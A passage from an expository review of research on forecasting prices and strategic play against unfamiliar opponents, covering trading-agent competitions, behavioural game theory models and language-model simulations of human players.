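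The two versions of ATTac come closer to a test on unfamiliar opponents. Both used the same learning algorithm, but one had learned from the 2001 preliminary games and the other from the 2002 preliminary games. The older version forecast without knowing the opponents' identities, and it tied with Walverine. The newer version did much worse, even though it had trained on games from the same tournament as the test.

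Wellman and colleagues suspect that a last-minute change of computing environment introduced a bug into the newer version. The 2002 preliminary games may also have been a poor guide to that year's final, but that should have hurt kavayaH too. Because of the suspected bug, we can't tell from the comparison whether more recent data would have helped. The older version's success does suggest that the relation it had learned between flight and hotel prices still held after a year of changes among the entrants.

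Wellman and colleagues argue that a method like Walverine's has an advantage when the competing agents keep changing, because past prices can be misleading. But Walverine needed an exact description of how customers' preferences are generated, which few real markets provide.

### Tougher opponents in the supply-chain game

In the supply-chain game, six agents run competing computer manufacturers for 220 simulated days. They buy components from suppliers, assemble 16 types of computer and sell them to customers. Customers send about 80 to 320 requests a day, each for a quantity of one type. Any agent can offer a price for a request, and the lowest offer wins. Agents never see each other's offers, but each morning they learn the highest and lowest prices at which each type sold the day before.

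Those daily reports give the forecaster an advantage that it lacks at the start of a travel game. If an aggressive rival has pushed prices down, the reports show the lower prices, though they don't identify the rival. Kiekintveld and colleagues contrast the two sources of information available to their agent, Deep Maize. Data from the current game reflect exactly the strategies being played, but they are sparse and give little indication of future prices. Records of past games are much more detailed and show how prices developed, but those games involved other combinations of strategies.

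Those combinations can make a large difference. The table shows Pardoe and Stone's figures for the average profit per game, in millions of dollars, of the six agents that reached the 2005 final. These agents played against random selections from a field of 25 in the seeding round and only against each other in the final.

| Agent | Seeding round | Final |
|---|---|---|
| TacTex-05 | 14.89 | 4.71 |
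| SouthamptonSCM | 10.05 | 1.60 |
| Mertacor | 9.30 | 0.55 |
| Deep Maize | 10.23 | −0.22 |
| MinneTAC | 9.86 | −0.31 |
| Maxon | 8.76 | −1.99 |

Each finalist earned between $8.5 million and $10.8 million less in the final than in the seeding round. Deep Maize's result was partly bad luck, since it lost its network connection in two games. Its average profit excluding those games was $2.06 million. The agents ranked second, third and fourth in the seeding round did not reach the final. Predicting each finalist's profit in the final from its seeding-round average would have been wrong by more than half in every case.

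Pardoe and Stone concluded that an agent's past behaviour might be a poor guide to how it would act in an unfamiliar market, and that its actions would also depend on things rivals can't observe, such as its stock of components. They suggested that games with similar market conditions but different agents could be more useful for training than games with the same agents in different conditions. Their forecaster for TacTex-06, the next year's agent, therefore modelled the market rather than individual rivals. It used 31 measurements, including the date, customer demand and recent prices, to predict how much the average price of each type of computer would change over the next ten days.

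### Training on one group of agents and testing on another

To see whether such a forecaster would work against other opponents, Pardoe and Stone ran 50 games with each of four groups of agents. They used programs that teams had released after earlier tournaments. TacTex-06 played in all four groups, alongside these five others:

| Group | Other agents |
|---|---|
| 1 | GeminiJK-05, Mertacor-05, MinneTAC-06, PhantAgent-06, RationalAgent-05 |
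| 2 | TacTex-05, Botticelli-05, CrocodileAgent-05, DeepMaize-05, GoBlueOval-05 |
| 3 | DeepMaize-06, Foreseer-05, Maxon-06, MinneTAC-05, PhantAgent-05 |
| 4 | TacTex-05, DeepMaize-06, Maxon-06, MinneTAC-06, PhantAgent-06 |

For each group, they trained a forecaster on 40 games and tested it on games from every group, keeping the test games out of training. For each test group, they also trained a forecaster on all the games from the other three groups. For comparison, they used a simple rule that fits a straight line to the last ten days' prices and extends it. The next table gives the root mean squared errors as fractions of a computer's base price, a fixed reference price, so 0.06 means an error of 6% of that price.

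| Trained on | Tested on Group 1 | Tested on Group 2 | Tested on Group 3 | Tested on Group 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 0.0606 | 0.0740 | 0.0657 | 0.0647 |
| Group 2 | 0.0636 | 0.0711 | 0.0676 | 0.0656 |
| Group 3 | 0.0641 | 0.0763 | 0.0615 | 0.0634 |
| Group 4 | 0.0640 | 0.0766 | 0.0637 | 0.0597 |
| The three other groups | 0.0620 | 0.0743 | 0.0641 | 0.0632 |
| Trend rule | 0.1173 | 0.1220 | 0.1074 | 0.1107 |

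In every column, the forecaster trained on the test group had the lowest error. The differences were statistically significant but small. A forecaster trained on one other group had an error 4% to 10% higher, a transfer penalty of 0.002 to 0.006. Even the worst of these forecasters had an error more than a third lower than the trend rule's. Training on all three other groups worked about as well as training on the best one alone, which is useful when nobody knows which past opponents the next ones will resemble.

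The groups in the table overlap. TacTex-06 affects prices in all of them, and Group 4 consists entirely of agents from the other three. A forecaster trained on those three groups therefore has data on every agent in Group 4, so testing it there shows only how well it handles a new mix of known opponents. When a forecaster is trained on Group 4 alone and tested on another group, or the reverse, the two groups still share two or three of their six agents.

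Groups 1, 2 and 3 have only TacTex-06 in common, so training on one of them and testing on another involves five new programs, though some are closely related to programs in the training group, such as the 2005 and 2006 versions of MinneTAC. The average transfer penalty was 0.0042 in these six tests and 0.0043 in the six tests between Group 4 and a single other group, so having some of the same opponents in training made no visible difference.

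The results for the forecasters trained on three groups support the same conclusion. On Group 4, where all the agents were familiar, the error was 0.0035 higher than that of the forecaster trained on Group 4 itself. On Group 2, where four of the agents were new, the difference was 0.0032. Forecasting was at least as hard with a new combination of known agents as with a mostly unfamiliar group. These small differences between a few groups don't establish a general rule, but they give little support to the idea that a forecaster for this market must be trained on the opponents it will face.

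One likely reason is that the forecaster starts from the current price and estimates only the change, so if tough opponents have lowered all the prices, the starting point already includes their effect. Nothing similar offset the effect of tough opponents on profits. Group 4 was the most competitive group, and Pardoe and Stone saw no sign that this harmed the other groups' forecasters. Those forecasters had low errors on Group 4, although their average penalty there was 8% of the error of Group 4's own forecaster, compared with 5% to 7% for the other groups.

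### How many games against the real opponents would have been as good?

Pardoe and Stone also tested their approach on the 16 games of the 2006 final. They compared a fixed forecaster, trained on the 150 games of Groups 1, 2 and 3, with one that learned only from games already played in the final. The fixed forecaster was at least as accurate until about eight games of the final were available, and somewhat less accurate after that. Training on 150 games with other combinations of agents was therefore about as useful as training on eight games with the same combination as in the final.

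That comparison probably favours the fixed forecaster, because four of TacTex-06's five rivals in the final had released their programs by the time of the analysis and appear in the training groups. During the tournament, only programs from 2005 were available. TacTex-06 played with a forecaster trained on those, but Pardoe and Stone don't report its error separately. They found that mixing games from both sources worked better than using either alone once six or more games from the final were available.

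TacTex-06 earned much more by forecasting price changes. In 30 games against a copy of itself that assumed prices would not change, it earned $4.27 million more per game than the copy. Against a copy that used the trend rule, it earned $1.79 million more. Both differences exceed the $1.70 million by which it won the final. The other agents in these games came from Group 4, so the results apply to one strong field of opponents.

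However, the more accurate forecast was not always the more profitable one. Kiekintveld and colleagues tested several forecasters inside Deep Maize. The baseline assumed that recent prices would continue. Two of the learned forecasters, which predicted price levels directly, were less accurate than the baseline on future prices, mainly because of errors on extremely high or low prices. Yet Deep Maize earned between $7.9 million and $9.4 million more per game with them than with the baseline. The learned forecasts helped it decide when to sell, and errors about prices at which it would never have traded did little harm. All these games had the same set of opponents, so the amounts might differ against others.

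### The 2007 Prediction Challenge

A tournament result depends on both an agent's forecasts and the decisions it bases on them, so an agent could forecast prices well and still lose through poor purchasing. To separate the two, Pardoe and Stone designed a contest in which teams competed on forecasts alone (*The 2007 TAC SCM Prediction Challenge*, 2008).

Before the contest, the organisers ran 48 supply-chain games that included their own simple agent, PAgent. The games were in three sets of 16, and each set had a different group of five opponents drawn at random from the public collection of released agents. The organisers kept the records and the opponents' identities secret. During the contest, a server replayed each game one day at a time, sending every entrant the messages that PAgent had received and sent. Entrants had to submit their forecasts for one day before seeing the next.

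This design gave all the entrants the same information and the same prices to predict, and prevented them from influencing those prices. In a live game, an entrant could have made its earlier forecasts come true through trades that moved the market towards them.

The entrants made four kinds of forecast. For computers, they predicted the winning price for each of the day's customer requests and the median price of each computer type 20 days later. For components, they predicted what suppliers would charge PAgent for that day's requests and for requests it would make 20 days later. The University of Texas at Austin's *TAC-SCM Prediction Challenge* (2009) reports results from a 2008 repeat that used the same software but new groups of opponents. Errors are again fractions of the base price.

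| Prices forecast | Year | TacTex | Deep Maize | Botticelli | Kshitij |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers, current | 2007 | 0.0455 | 0.0468 | 0.0471 | 0.0487 |
| Computers, current | 2008 | 0.0478 | 0.0513 | 0.0531 | – |
| Computers, in 20 days | 2007 | 0.0916 | 0.0959 | 0.1024 | 0.1109 |
| Computers, in 20 days | 2008 | 0.0873 | 0.0975 | 0.0993 | – |
| Components, current | 2007 | 0.0428 | 0.0392 | 0.0417 | 0.1333 |
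| Components, current | 2008 | 0.0351 | 0.0348 | 0.0403 | – |
| Components, in 20 days | 2007 | 0.1034 | 0.0943 | 0.0970 | 0.1389 |
| Components, in 20 days | 2008 | 0.1023 | 0.1028 | 0.0996 | – |

Deep Maize had the best average rank in 2007 and TacTex in 2008. Forecasts for 20 days ahead had roughly twice the error of those for current prices. These are large errors for businesses with thin margins. The finalists in the full 2007 tournament made average profits of 1% to 7.5% of sales.

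When the opponents changed in 2008, all three returning teams had larger errors on current computer prices but smaller ones on current component prices, so the change did not cause a general loss of accuracy. Because the three teams' errors moved in the same direction for each type of price, the games themselves may have differed in difficulty, although the teams could also have changed their programs between the contests.

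In the 2007 contest, the entrants ranked in much the same order on all three sets of games. Pardoe and Stone found this notable because each team had chosen its own training games, yet they saw no sign that teams did best on the set most like those games. The sets did differ in difficulty, with Set B having the easiest computer prices to predict but the hardest component prices.

The hidden opponents were not necessarily new to the entrants. Anyone could download the released agents and run practice games with them, and PAgent's program was public too. TacTex's team trained its forecaster on many games between PAgent and various groups of these agents, but it could not know which five would appear together. Some agents, including PhantAgent06 and Maxon06, played in two of the three sets. For a team that had prepared this way, the Challenge was mainly a test on new mixes of known opponents.

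### Errors caused by a single opponent

Average errors can hide brief failures. On day 201 of the games in Set A, errors in predicting current component prices jumped for all three leading entrants. Pardoe and Stone traced this to one opponent, MinneTAC05, which sent suppliers very large requests that day and then turned down their offers, presumably to raise prices for its rivals. TacTex and Botticelli returned to normal accuracy in two days and Deep Maize in three.

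Two other opponents had similar effects on computer prices. Tiancalli06 suddenly cut its prices on day 202 of the games in Set C, and GeminiJK05 did the same on day 209 in Set B. Each habit appeared only in the sets where that program played. A forecaster that missed these cuts could recover quickly because the new prices soon appeared in its daily information. The same error would matter more in a market that ran for only a few days, or where one bad forecast could lead to a large purchase.

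The start of each game was also difficult for methods that rely on current prices, because they had few prices to go on against unfamiliar opponents. In the middle of games, TacTex had the lowest error of the leading three in every category except component prices 20 days ahead. But in the first 20 days, its error on current component prices was 0.087, compared with 0.048 for Deep Maize. These early errors put TacTex third overall in that category.

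Deep Maize usually predicted current computer prices less accurately than TacTex, but it did better in the games that were hardest for all the agents to predict. It looked for similar situations in past games and averaged what had happened next. Pardoe and Stone suggest that this method handled unusual prices better, while the other methods were tuned to typical games.

### Did past games help?

Botticelli's results raise doubts about how much the learned forecasters gained from past games. Botticelli used simple rules in three of the four categories (Chen, Greenwald and Bascetincelik, 2007, *Learning to Predict Prices in a Supply Chain Management Game*). Its rule for current computer prices combined the previous day's highest and lowest prices with PAgent's record of winning and losing offers. The rule needed no data from other games, yet its error was only 4% higher than TacTex's in the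 2007 final round. On current component prices, Botticelli's rule beat TacTex.

The team had also tried machine learning. In the qualifying round, one such method had an error of 0.055 on current computer prices, compared with 0.047 for the simple rule. Using older data from the same game, or data from past games, made the forecasts worse. Chen and colleagues concluded that market conditions and prices might not have much of a consistent relation from one game to the next, though more sophisticated methods might find one.

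This seems to contradict the four-group experiment, in which forecasters trained on other agents' games did well. The difference is probably due partly to how far ahead prices were forecast. Kiekintveld and colleagues found that one day's average price predicts the next day's almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.99, so data from past games can do little to improve a next-day forecast. It helps more with longer-range forecasts. For computer prices 20 days ahead, the error of TacTex's learned forecaster was 11% lower than that of Botticelli's rule in 2007 and 12% lower than that of Botticelli's forecast in 2008. Even Chen and colleagues found machine learning slightly better for component prices 20 days ahead, the only category where they used it in the final round.

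The entrants' errors also suggest that longer forecasts left more room for skill. Across the 48 games, TacTex's and Botticelli's errors on current computer prices had a correlation of 0.97, so a game that was hard for one was hard for the other. For prices 20 days ahead, the correlation was only 0.49. TacTex handled some situations correctly that Botticelli did not, which couldn't happen if all the remaining error were unavoidable noise.

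### From software markets to other markets

In these experiments, researchers can replace five opponents while keeping the rules, the pattern of demand and one agent the same, then play 50 games to average out the noise. No one could control a real market for computers this closely. The results show that price forecasts can hold up against new opponents when the market works the same way and the forecaster can see recent prices.

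These results are weaker evidence about markets where opponents differ more. The entrants were programs written by research teams for the same contest, and Pardoe and Stone observe that many supply-chain agents have a similar overall design. These agents divide the problem into smaller tasks, make predictions for each and choose the action with the best expected result. Five unfamiliar programs of this kind may be much less novel to a forecaster than one human trader with a different plan.

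Market prices also depend on many participants, which can reduce the effect of a newcomer. Replacing one agent in the travel game changes the source of an eighth of the demand, whereas when Emil replaced Ben in the two-bidder auction, half the bids came from a new strategy. Having many participants helps less in the supply-chain game, where the lowest offer wins and a single aggressive seller can lower prices for everyone. A forecaster that predicts market prices well may still predict any one rival's offers poorly, a task Pardoe and Stone chose to avoid.

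The opponents were also fixed programs. A released program may adjust its prices during a game, but its developers don't rewrite it when a competitor starts to forecast better. In a lasting market they would, and Pardoe and Stone leave open how well their methods would work if the other agents also adapted.

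## How well can play be forecast in games absent from the training data?

A forecaster in the supply-chain market could start from yesterday's prices, which already reflected any new opponent's behavior. When people play a game once against a stranger, no such record exists, so the forecaster has to predict a first move from the rules and payoffs alone. Most research uses small games whose payoffs fit in a table, but some recent experiments use language models to forecast play in games described in words.

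### How people choose in an unfamiliar game

In a *matrix game*, two players each choose an action without seeing the other's choice, and a table lists what each earns for every combination. Suppose Ann chooses between A and B while Ben chooses between C and D. If Ben plays C, Ann earns 60 from A and 40 from B. If he plays D, she earns 20 from A and 50 from B. Ben earns 10 more from C than from D whatever Ann does. In equilibrium, Ben therefore plays C and Ann plays A, so an equilibrium forecaster gives A a probability of 100%.

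People often don't reason this far when a game is new to them. *Level-k* models assume that each player thinks only a limited number of steps ahead. A level-0 player follows a simple rule, such as choosing at random. A level-1 player best-responds to a level-0 opponent, a level-2 player best-responds to a level-1 opponent, and so on. At level 1, Ann expects Ben to choose at random. A is then worth 40 to her on average and B is worth 45, so she plays B. At level 2, she expects Ben to choose C because it is worth more to him, so she plays A.

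*Quantal response* models allow for mistakes, and assume that people make costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. The usual formula for the probability that Ann plays A is

p(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−η[EU(A) − EU(B)])).

EU(A) and EU(B) are the average payoffs she expects from each action, and η measures how strongly she responds to the difference. If η is zero, she chooses at random, and as η grows, she comes closer to a best response. With η at 0.1, a level-1 Ann plays A 38% of the time. A level-2 Ann who knows that Ben also makes mistakes expects him to play C 73% of the time, and plays A 66% of the time. *Cognitive hierarchy* models are similar, except that each player responds to a mixture of all the lower levels.

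Each of these models has only a few parameters and takes the game's payoffs as inputs, so it can forecast play for any payoff matrix, however unlike the ones in the data. The forecast will be good only if people reason to the same depth and make mistakes at the same rate in the new game as in the old ones.

### New matrix games from the same pool

A level-k forecast depends heavily on what level-0 players do, because every higher level responds to them directly or indirectly. Wright and Leyton-Brown compared models of this kind on ten published experiments and found that more realistic level-0 rules made the forecasts considerably better. For example, a level-0 player might pick the action with the highest possible payoff or the best worst case. GameNet, a neural network they introduced with Hartford in 2016, instead learns the level-0 rule from data and then adds steps of strategic reasoning.

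D'Eon, Murad and colleagues (2025) prove in *ElementaryNet* that GameNet's level-0 part is flexible enough to reason strategically by itself. For instance, it can find the action that offers the opponent the highest possible payoff and respond to that. They therefore designed a network, ElementaryNet, that can't do this. It first reduces the two players' payoffs in each cell of the table to a single number, such as their sum or difference. This discards information that a player would need to both predict the opponent and respond well.

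D'Eon and colleagues pooled 366 games and 26,553 choices from 12 studies to compare the networks. They trained on 80% of the games, used 10% to tune the settings and tested on the other 10%. On its own, ElementaryNet forecast choices less accurately than a two-parameter model whose level-0 players choose at random. Adding one step of strategic reasoning made its accuracy statistically indistinguishable from that of the full GameNet. Forecasting these games well evidently requires some strategic reasoning, but one step is enough. Adding a second or third step made ElementaryNet's forecasts worse, possibly because the more flexible models overfitted.

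The test games were new to the networks, but they came from the same pool as the training games. One study supplied 200 of the 366 games, so on average more than half of each test set came from a study that also supplied much of the training set. Holding out a whole study at a time would have tested the networks on new families of games. The error also depended heavily on which games fell into which set. D'Eon and colleagues needed 250 different splits to get precise averages, so the result of any one split, with about 37 test games, could have been misleading.

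They also rescaled the payoffs so that every game had the same mean and spread. This removes the effects of inflation over three decades of experiments, but also prevents the test from showing whether a model fitted to small stakes would work for large ones.

Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (*Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, 2024) overcame the shortage of games by generating 2,416, each with two actions per player. The largest earlier comparison had one-seventeenth as many. They recruited 4,900 people online to play 20 games each without feedback, and recorded 93,460 choices.

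To cover the possibilities evenly, they used a classification that sorts such games into 144 types by how each player ranks the four outcomes. They generated games of every type that has an equilibrium in which neither player randomises. This excluded 18 types, including matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ.

They scored each model by its *completeness*:

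completeness = (error of random guessing − error of the model) / (error of random guessing − error of the network).

The benchmark is a neural network trained on the same data with no theory built in. A model that does no better than random guessing scores 0%, and one that matches the network scores 100%. Each score is an average over two measures of accuracy.

| Model | Completeness |
|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 24% |
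| Level-1 quantal response with risk aversion | 82% |
| Level-2, with mistake rates that vary by game | 96% |
| Mistake rates and depth of reasoning both vary by game | 97% |

A score of 100% is not the noise floor. It is only what one network achieved, and a better model could exceed it.

The last two models use neural networks to estimate some of the behavioural parameters from each game's payoffs. Most of their advantage comes from letting η vary, because people respond less precisely to payoffs in complicated games. Lucas described a similar problem in economic models. The value of η changes with the game, even though it looks like a fixed trait of the players, so a value estimated from easy games would overstate how precisely people respond in hard ones.

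Zhu and colleagues tested all the models by cross-validation, so the test games came from the same generator as the training games. They then ran a preregistered follow-up with 500 new games and new participants, using an index of complexity based on features such as the number of reasoning steps a game requires and how unequal its payoffs are. In games that scored higher on this index, people took longer to choose (a correlation of 0.23) and were less sure of their choices (0.24). Their choices also followed the payoffs less closely, as in the first experiment.

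The correlations are small, but the one for response time is close to the 0.21 found in the original games. The index therefore seems to carry over to new people and new games of the same kind. These results don't show whether it would work for games with more actions or for the types of games that the generator left out.

### Using a language model to forecast people

GameNet and the models that Zhu and colleagues fitted take a table of payoffs as input, so someone has to redesign the model if a new rule doesn't fit in the table. A language model can read the rules in ordinary English. In *General Social Agents*, Manning and Horton (2026) tested whether this flexibility leads to good forecasts. They instructed GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, to play a game many times, and treated the distribution of its answers as a forecast of how people would play.

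The starting point was a game that Arad and Rubinstein published in 2012. Two players each ask for between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one less than the other also gets a bonus of 20. The obvious request is 20, but a player who expects the other to ask for 20 will ask for 19, a player who expects 19 will ask for 18, and so on. A player's request therefore suggests how many steps ahead the player has thought.

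Arad and Rubinstein also tested two variants. In the *cycle* version, a player who asks for 20 also wins the bonus if the other player asks for 11. In the *costless* version, every number below 20 pays 17, so going below 19 costs nothing extra. The table shows the percentage of students who chose each number, alongside two forecasts.

| | 16 or less | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
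| Students, basic version | 20 | 32 | 30 | 12 | 6 |
| Students, cycle version | 7 | 10 | 22 | 47 | 13 |
| Students, costless version | 16 | 9 | 21 | 40 | 15 |
| Equilibrium, basic and cycle versions | 50 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| Cognitive hierarchy, basic version | 13 | 4 | 45 | 36 | 2 |

In equilibrium, every request from 15 to 20 earns an average of 20 shekels, so players have no reason to prefer any of them. Half the requests should be 16 or below in equilibrium, but only 20% of the students went that low. The cognitive hierarchy forecast assumes an average of 1.5 steps of reasoning, a typical value in earlier experiments. It predicts too many requests for 18 and 19 and almost none for 17, the students' most common choice.

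The cycle version has the same equilibrium as the basic one, but the share of students who asked for 19 rose from 12% to 47%. A forecast based on either the equilibrium or the frequencies from the basic version would have missed this increase.

Without special instructions, GPT-4o also did poorly, asking for 19 in 87% of its plays of the basic version. Manning and Horton cite a 2024 finding by Gao and colleagues that several language models nearly always choose 19, even after fine-tuning or when told to answer as people of different backgrounds. Asking for 19 is a sensible way to play, but it is a bad forecast of a group because people choose many different numbers.

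Manning and Horton wrote ten alternative instructions, most of them describing a depth of reasoning, such as "You vary between a 1, 2, and 3-level thinker." They had GPT-4o play 100 times under each instruction, then found the mixture of instructions that produced play closest to that of the 108 students who had played the basic version. The quoted instruction received 47% of the weight, and a similar one covering levels 0 to 5 received 34%. An instruction to choose randomly among the lower numbers received 11%, and "You are Homo Economicus" received none.

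Error here is the *KL divergence*, the average of log(P/Q) over people's choices, where P is how often people chose a number and Q is the probability the forecast gave it. A perfect forecast scores zero. The mixture reduced the error on the basic version from 2.7 to 0.3.

A good fit to one game is weak evidence that a set of instructions will forecast play in another, as Manning and Horton showed with three sets that have nothing to do with strategic reasoning. One set named historical figures, and its best mixture was 89% Julius Caesar. Another used Myers-Briggs personality types. The third consisted of ten instructions, each to always pick a particular number, and it matched the students perfectly because its weights copied how often they chose each number. On the cycle and costless versions, all three sets forecast worse than GPT-4o with no instructions. The reasoning instructions, with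 their weights unchanged, reduced the error from 0.95 to 0.28 on the cycle version and from 0.93 to 0.15 on the costless one.

GPT-4o's training data may have included descriptions of these published games. Manning and Horton therefore created four new ones, three with numbers from 1 to 10 and one with numbers from 1 to 7, and fixed all the forecasts before 955 people played them online. The reasoning mixture's error was 53% to 73% lower than that of uninstructed GPT-4o. Each of the three unrelated sets was no better than uninstructed GPT-4o in at least two of the four games.

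The 2012 students' choices, shifted down by ten, served as another forecast for the three games with choices from 1 to 10. The reasoning mixture beat this forecast in the basic and cycle versions but not in the costless one. Beating the student data in two games is a stronger result than beating uninstructed GPT-4o, because a researcher without a language model would naturally use the closest human data.

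### A test on 1,490 games

Four games chosen by the researchers can't show how well the method works in general. For their largest experiment, Manning and Horton defined a family of 883,320 games, which includes the original game, by varying the range of numbers, the size of the bonus, the fixed payment and the rule for winning the bonus. In some games, players win the bonus by choosing the same number; in others, they win by choosing different numbers; and in others, only one player can win. They drew 1,500 games at random and assigned about three people to each. After exclusions, 4,249 people and 1,490 games remained. They had settled the instructions and weights months earlier, before they defined the family.

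To compare two forecasts, they divided the probability one gave to the number a person chose by the probability the other gave it. If a person picks 14, and the forecasts gave 14 probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, the ratio is 1.5. They averaged the logarithms of these ratios within each game and then across games. The table gives the average ratios, first for the reasoning mixture against each alternative and then for each forecast against uniform guessing, which gives every number the same probability. The second column can be calculated from the first.

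| Forecast | Advantage of the reasoning mixture | Compared with uniform guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mixture | – | 1.22 |
| Uniform guessing | 1.22 | 1.00 |
| Equilibrium | 1.38 | 0.88 |
| Cognitive hierarchy | 1.48 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o without instructions | 1.54 | 0.79 |
| One number picked at random | 4.21 | 0.29 |

The reasoning mixture did best, and every comparison was statistically significant. All of them were preregistered except the one with the cognitive hierarchy model, which Manning and Horton added after readers suggested it. Equilibrium, cognitive hierarchy and uninstructed GPT-4o all did worse than uniform guessing, so the mixture's advantages of 1.38 to 1.54 over them partly reflect their poor predictions. Its advantage of 1.22 over uniform guessing is a better measure of how much it could predict.

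Uniform guessing did well partly because this score heavily penalises confident mistakes. For every forecast except the cognitive hierarchy and uniform ones, Manning and Horton assumed that people choose at random 20% of the time. In the experiment, 59% of the equilibria were single numbers. In a game with ten options, the forecast from such an equilibrium gives that number a probability of 0.82 and each of the others 0.02, while uniform guessing gives each option 0.10. The equilibrium forecast then beats uniform guessing only if people choose the equilibrium number more than 43% of the time. Equilibrium may still contain useful information, since a forecast that assumed more random play could have scored better. Manning and Horton also tried assuming 5%, 10% and 30% random play, and the reasoning mixture still scored better than all the alternatives.

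People chose the number the mixture rated most likely 24% of the time, and one of its top three 53% of the time. Uniform random guessing would have scored roughly 9% and 27%. The mixture was not significantly worse than any alternative under any of the eleven bonus rules, but under four of them it was not significantly better than uniform guessing.

The experiment had about three people per game, which is enough to compare forecasts across the family but not to estimate the noise floor in a particular game. It also had no forecaster trained on other games from the same family, so the transfer penalty is unknown. An advantage of 1.22 over uniform guessing could therefore be close to the best possible or far below it.

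Because the games were a random sample, the results apply to the whole family, though an error in the sampling made the weights slightly uneven. They don't extend to auctions, bargaining or repeated play. The test is much harder than a random split because the mixture was fitted to one game and then used to forecast play in other games in the family with different objectives.

Manning and Horton suggest that such agents are less exposed to the Lucas critique, if exposed at all, because a language model can interpret a new rule and adapt its answer. The cycle and costless results partly support this, because the forecasts moved in the right direction when the rules changed. But the weights on the depths of reasoning are still fixed numbers estimated from 108 students. The online participants chose differently from the students in games where, as Manning and Horton point out, a fixed set of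 level-k players would have made equivalent choices, so either the people or the setting had changed the mixture of depths.

### Sharing money

The same method worked for games about fairness, though less well in the final test. Manning and Horton used six decisions from experiments by Charness and Rabin, in which one person chooses between two ways of splitting money with another. Their instructions included ratings from 1 to 10 for three traits: concern for the total payout, self-interest and dislike of inequality. Searching for the best ratings reduced the average error in the predicted share of people choosing each option from 0.42 to 0.20.

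Manning and Horton next applied the same ratings to 20 two-stage games, in which the first player either accepts a given split or lets the second player choose between two others. The error fell from 0.52 with uninstructed GPT-4o to 0.17 with the fitted agents for first players, and from 0.29 to 0.15 for second players. This comparison again exaggerates the achievement, because a constant forecast of 50% would have had errors of 0.21 and 0.27, based on the human results they reprint. The fitted agents were therefore only slightly better than a constant forecast for first players, but much better for second players.

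The final test used eight new three-player games and 494 new participants. The error was 0.206, 21% lower than the 0.259 for uninstructed GPT-4o. This was a smaller reduction than in the two-player games, where the error fell by about half or more. Agents with ratings for swimming ability, taxidermy and fondness for a television comedy had an error of 0.264. People split fairly evenly between the two options in most of these games, so a constant forecast of 50% would have been a useful comparison here too.

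### Players who follow a known formula

Nobody knows the true rule behind human players' choices. Researchers can instead simulate players who follow a known formula, then check whether a model reproduces their behaviour when the formula changes. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) does this with criminal trials from the Old Bailey in London. In each game, a prosecutor presents evidence to a court in three rounds. A language model plays the court and must update its belief that the defendant is guilty as a given formula prescribes.

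One of the formulas, Grether's model, is easiest to understand in terms of odds:

new odds of guilt = (likelihood ratio)^β × (old odds)^α.

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the defendant is guilty than if not. Setting α and β to 1 gives Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs. Suppose the court starts with a 50% belief in guilt and hears evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4. Its belief rises to 80% under Bayes' rule, 67% with β at 0.5, and 94% with β at 2. Another formula, *affine distortion*, mixes the Bayesian belief with a reference belief in proportions set by a parameter χ. With χ at 0.5 and the starting belief as the reference, the court would reach 65%. In *motivated updating*, the strength of the pull towards the reference belief depends on what the court gains by staying near it.

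Cheng and colleagues trained three small language models to follow the formulas by rewarding beliefs close to the correct ones. They tested the models on 150 cases with parameters they describe as outside the training distribution. The table gives the average gap between each model's belief and the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Language model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
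| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.237 | 0.175 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.266 | 0.170 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.280 | 0.232 |

Error fell by 26.5% on average, but much of the test used parameter values within the training range. According to the ranges in the paper, training used values of α and β from 0 to 2, and all the test values for Grether's model lie between 0.1 and 2. For the other two formulas, training used values of χ from 0.5 to 1, while the test values were either 0.01 to 0.08 or 0.92 to 0.99. Only the lower group is outside the training range, and it would make up about 50 of the 150 cases.

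In a second experiment, Cheng and colleagues trained the models on Grether's formula alone, then tested them on Bayes' rule, affine distortion and motivated updating. Error fell from 0.281 to 0.226 for Llama and from 0.255 to 0.183 for Mistral. For Qwen it fell only from 0.260 to 0.245, which is within the margin of error. The models did best on Bayes' rule and worst on motivated updating, the formula least like Grether's. Only affine distortion and motivated updating were new to the models, because Bayes' rule is a special case of Grether's formula with parameter values in the middle of the training range.

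This is evidence that a small model can learn a way of updating beliefs and partly extend it to similar ones. The correct answers came from formulas, so the result isn't evidence about human courts. Cheng and colleagues also compared their method with real verdicts from 446 sessions of the Old Bailey. Stronger language models matched the verdicts roughly 4.7% to 9.1% better when given values of α and β than when told to adopt a judge's persona. But those values came from the verdicts of the same sessions, so the comparison doesn't show how well the method would predict a new court.

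### Forecasting strength and forecasting moves

When the players are language models, a forecaster might predict what they will do or how well they will play. *GENSTRAT* tests the second kind of forecast. Its ranking of models on 50 generated betting games carried over to new games from the same generator and, less closely, to card games without betting.

The forecasts come from a simple model. Each player m has a strength α_m, and when i plays j the expected margin in chips is

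margin = α_i − α_j.

The strengths are estimates from 40,412 matches between twelve models. GPT-5.4, for example, has a strength of 0.64 and Llama-3.3-70B has −2.56, so the expected margin between them is 3.2 chips per game.

The models also ranked similarly on games much less like the originals. *GENSTRAT* includes six further games made with the same software: three card games, a board game, a market and a negotiation. For ten models, the rank correlation with the original ranking was between 0.66 and 0.88 on each game separately, and 0.95 on all six together. Swapping four pairs of neighbours in a ranking of ten would give a correlation of 0.95. The original ranking still predicted the new results after controlling for the models' positions on a general leaderboard, with a partial correlation of 0.90, though the confidence interval is wide (0.34 to 1.00).

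A forecaster can be right about players' strength without being able to predict their moves. In Arad and Rubinstein's game, someone who always asks for 15 and someone who always asks for 20 both average 20 shekels against an equilibrium opponent. A forecaster could predict these equal earnings without knowing which number either player will choose. Strength is also an average over many deals, so much of the randomness in individual moves cancels out. A rank correlation depends only on the order of the players, which is easy to get right when some are much weaker than the rest.

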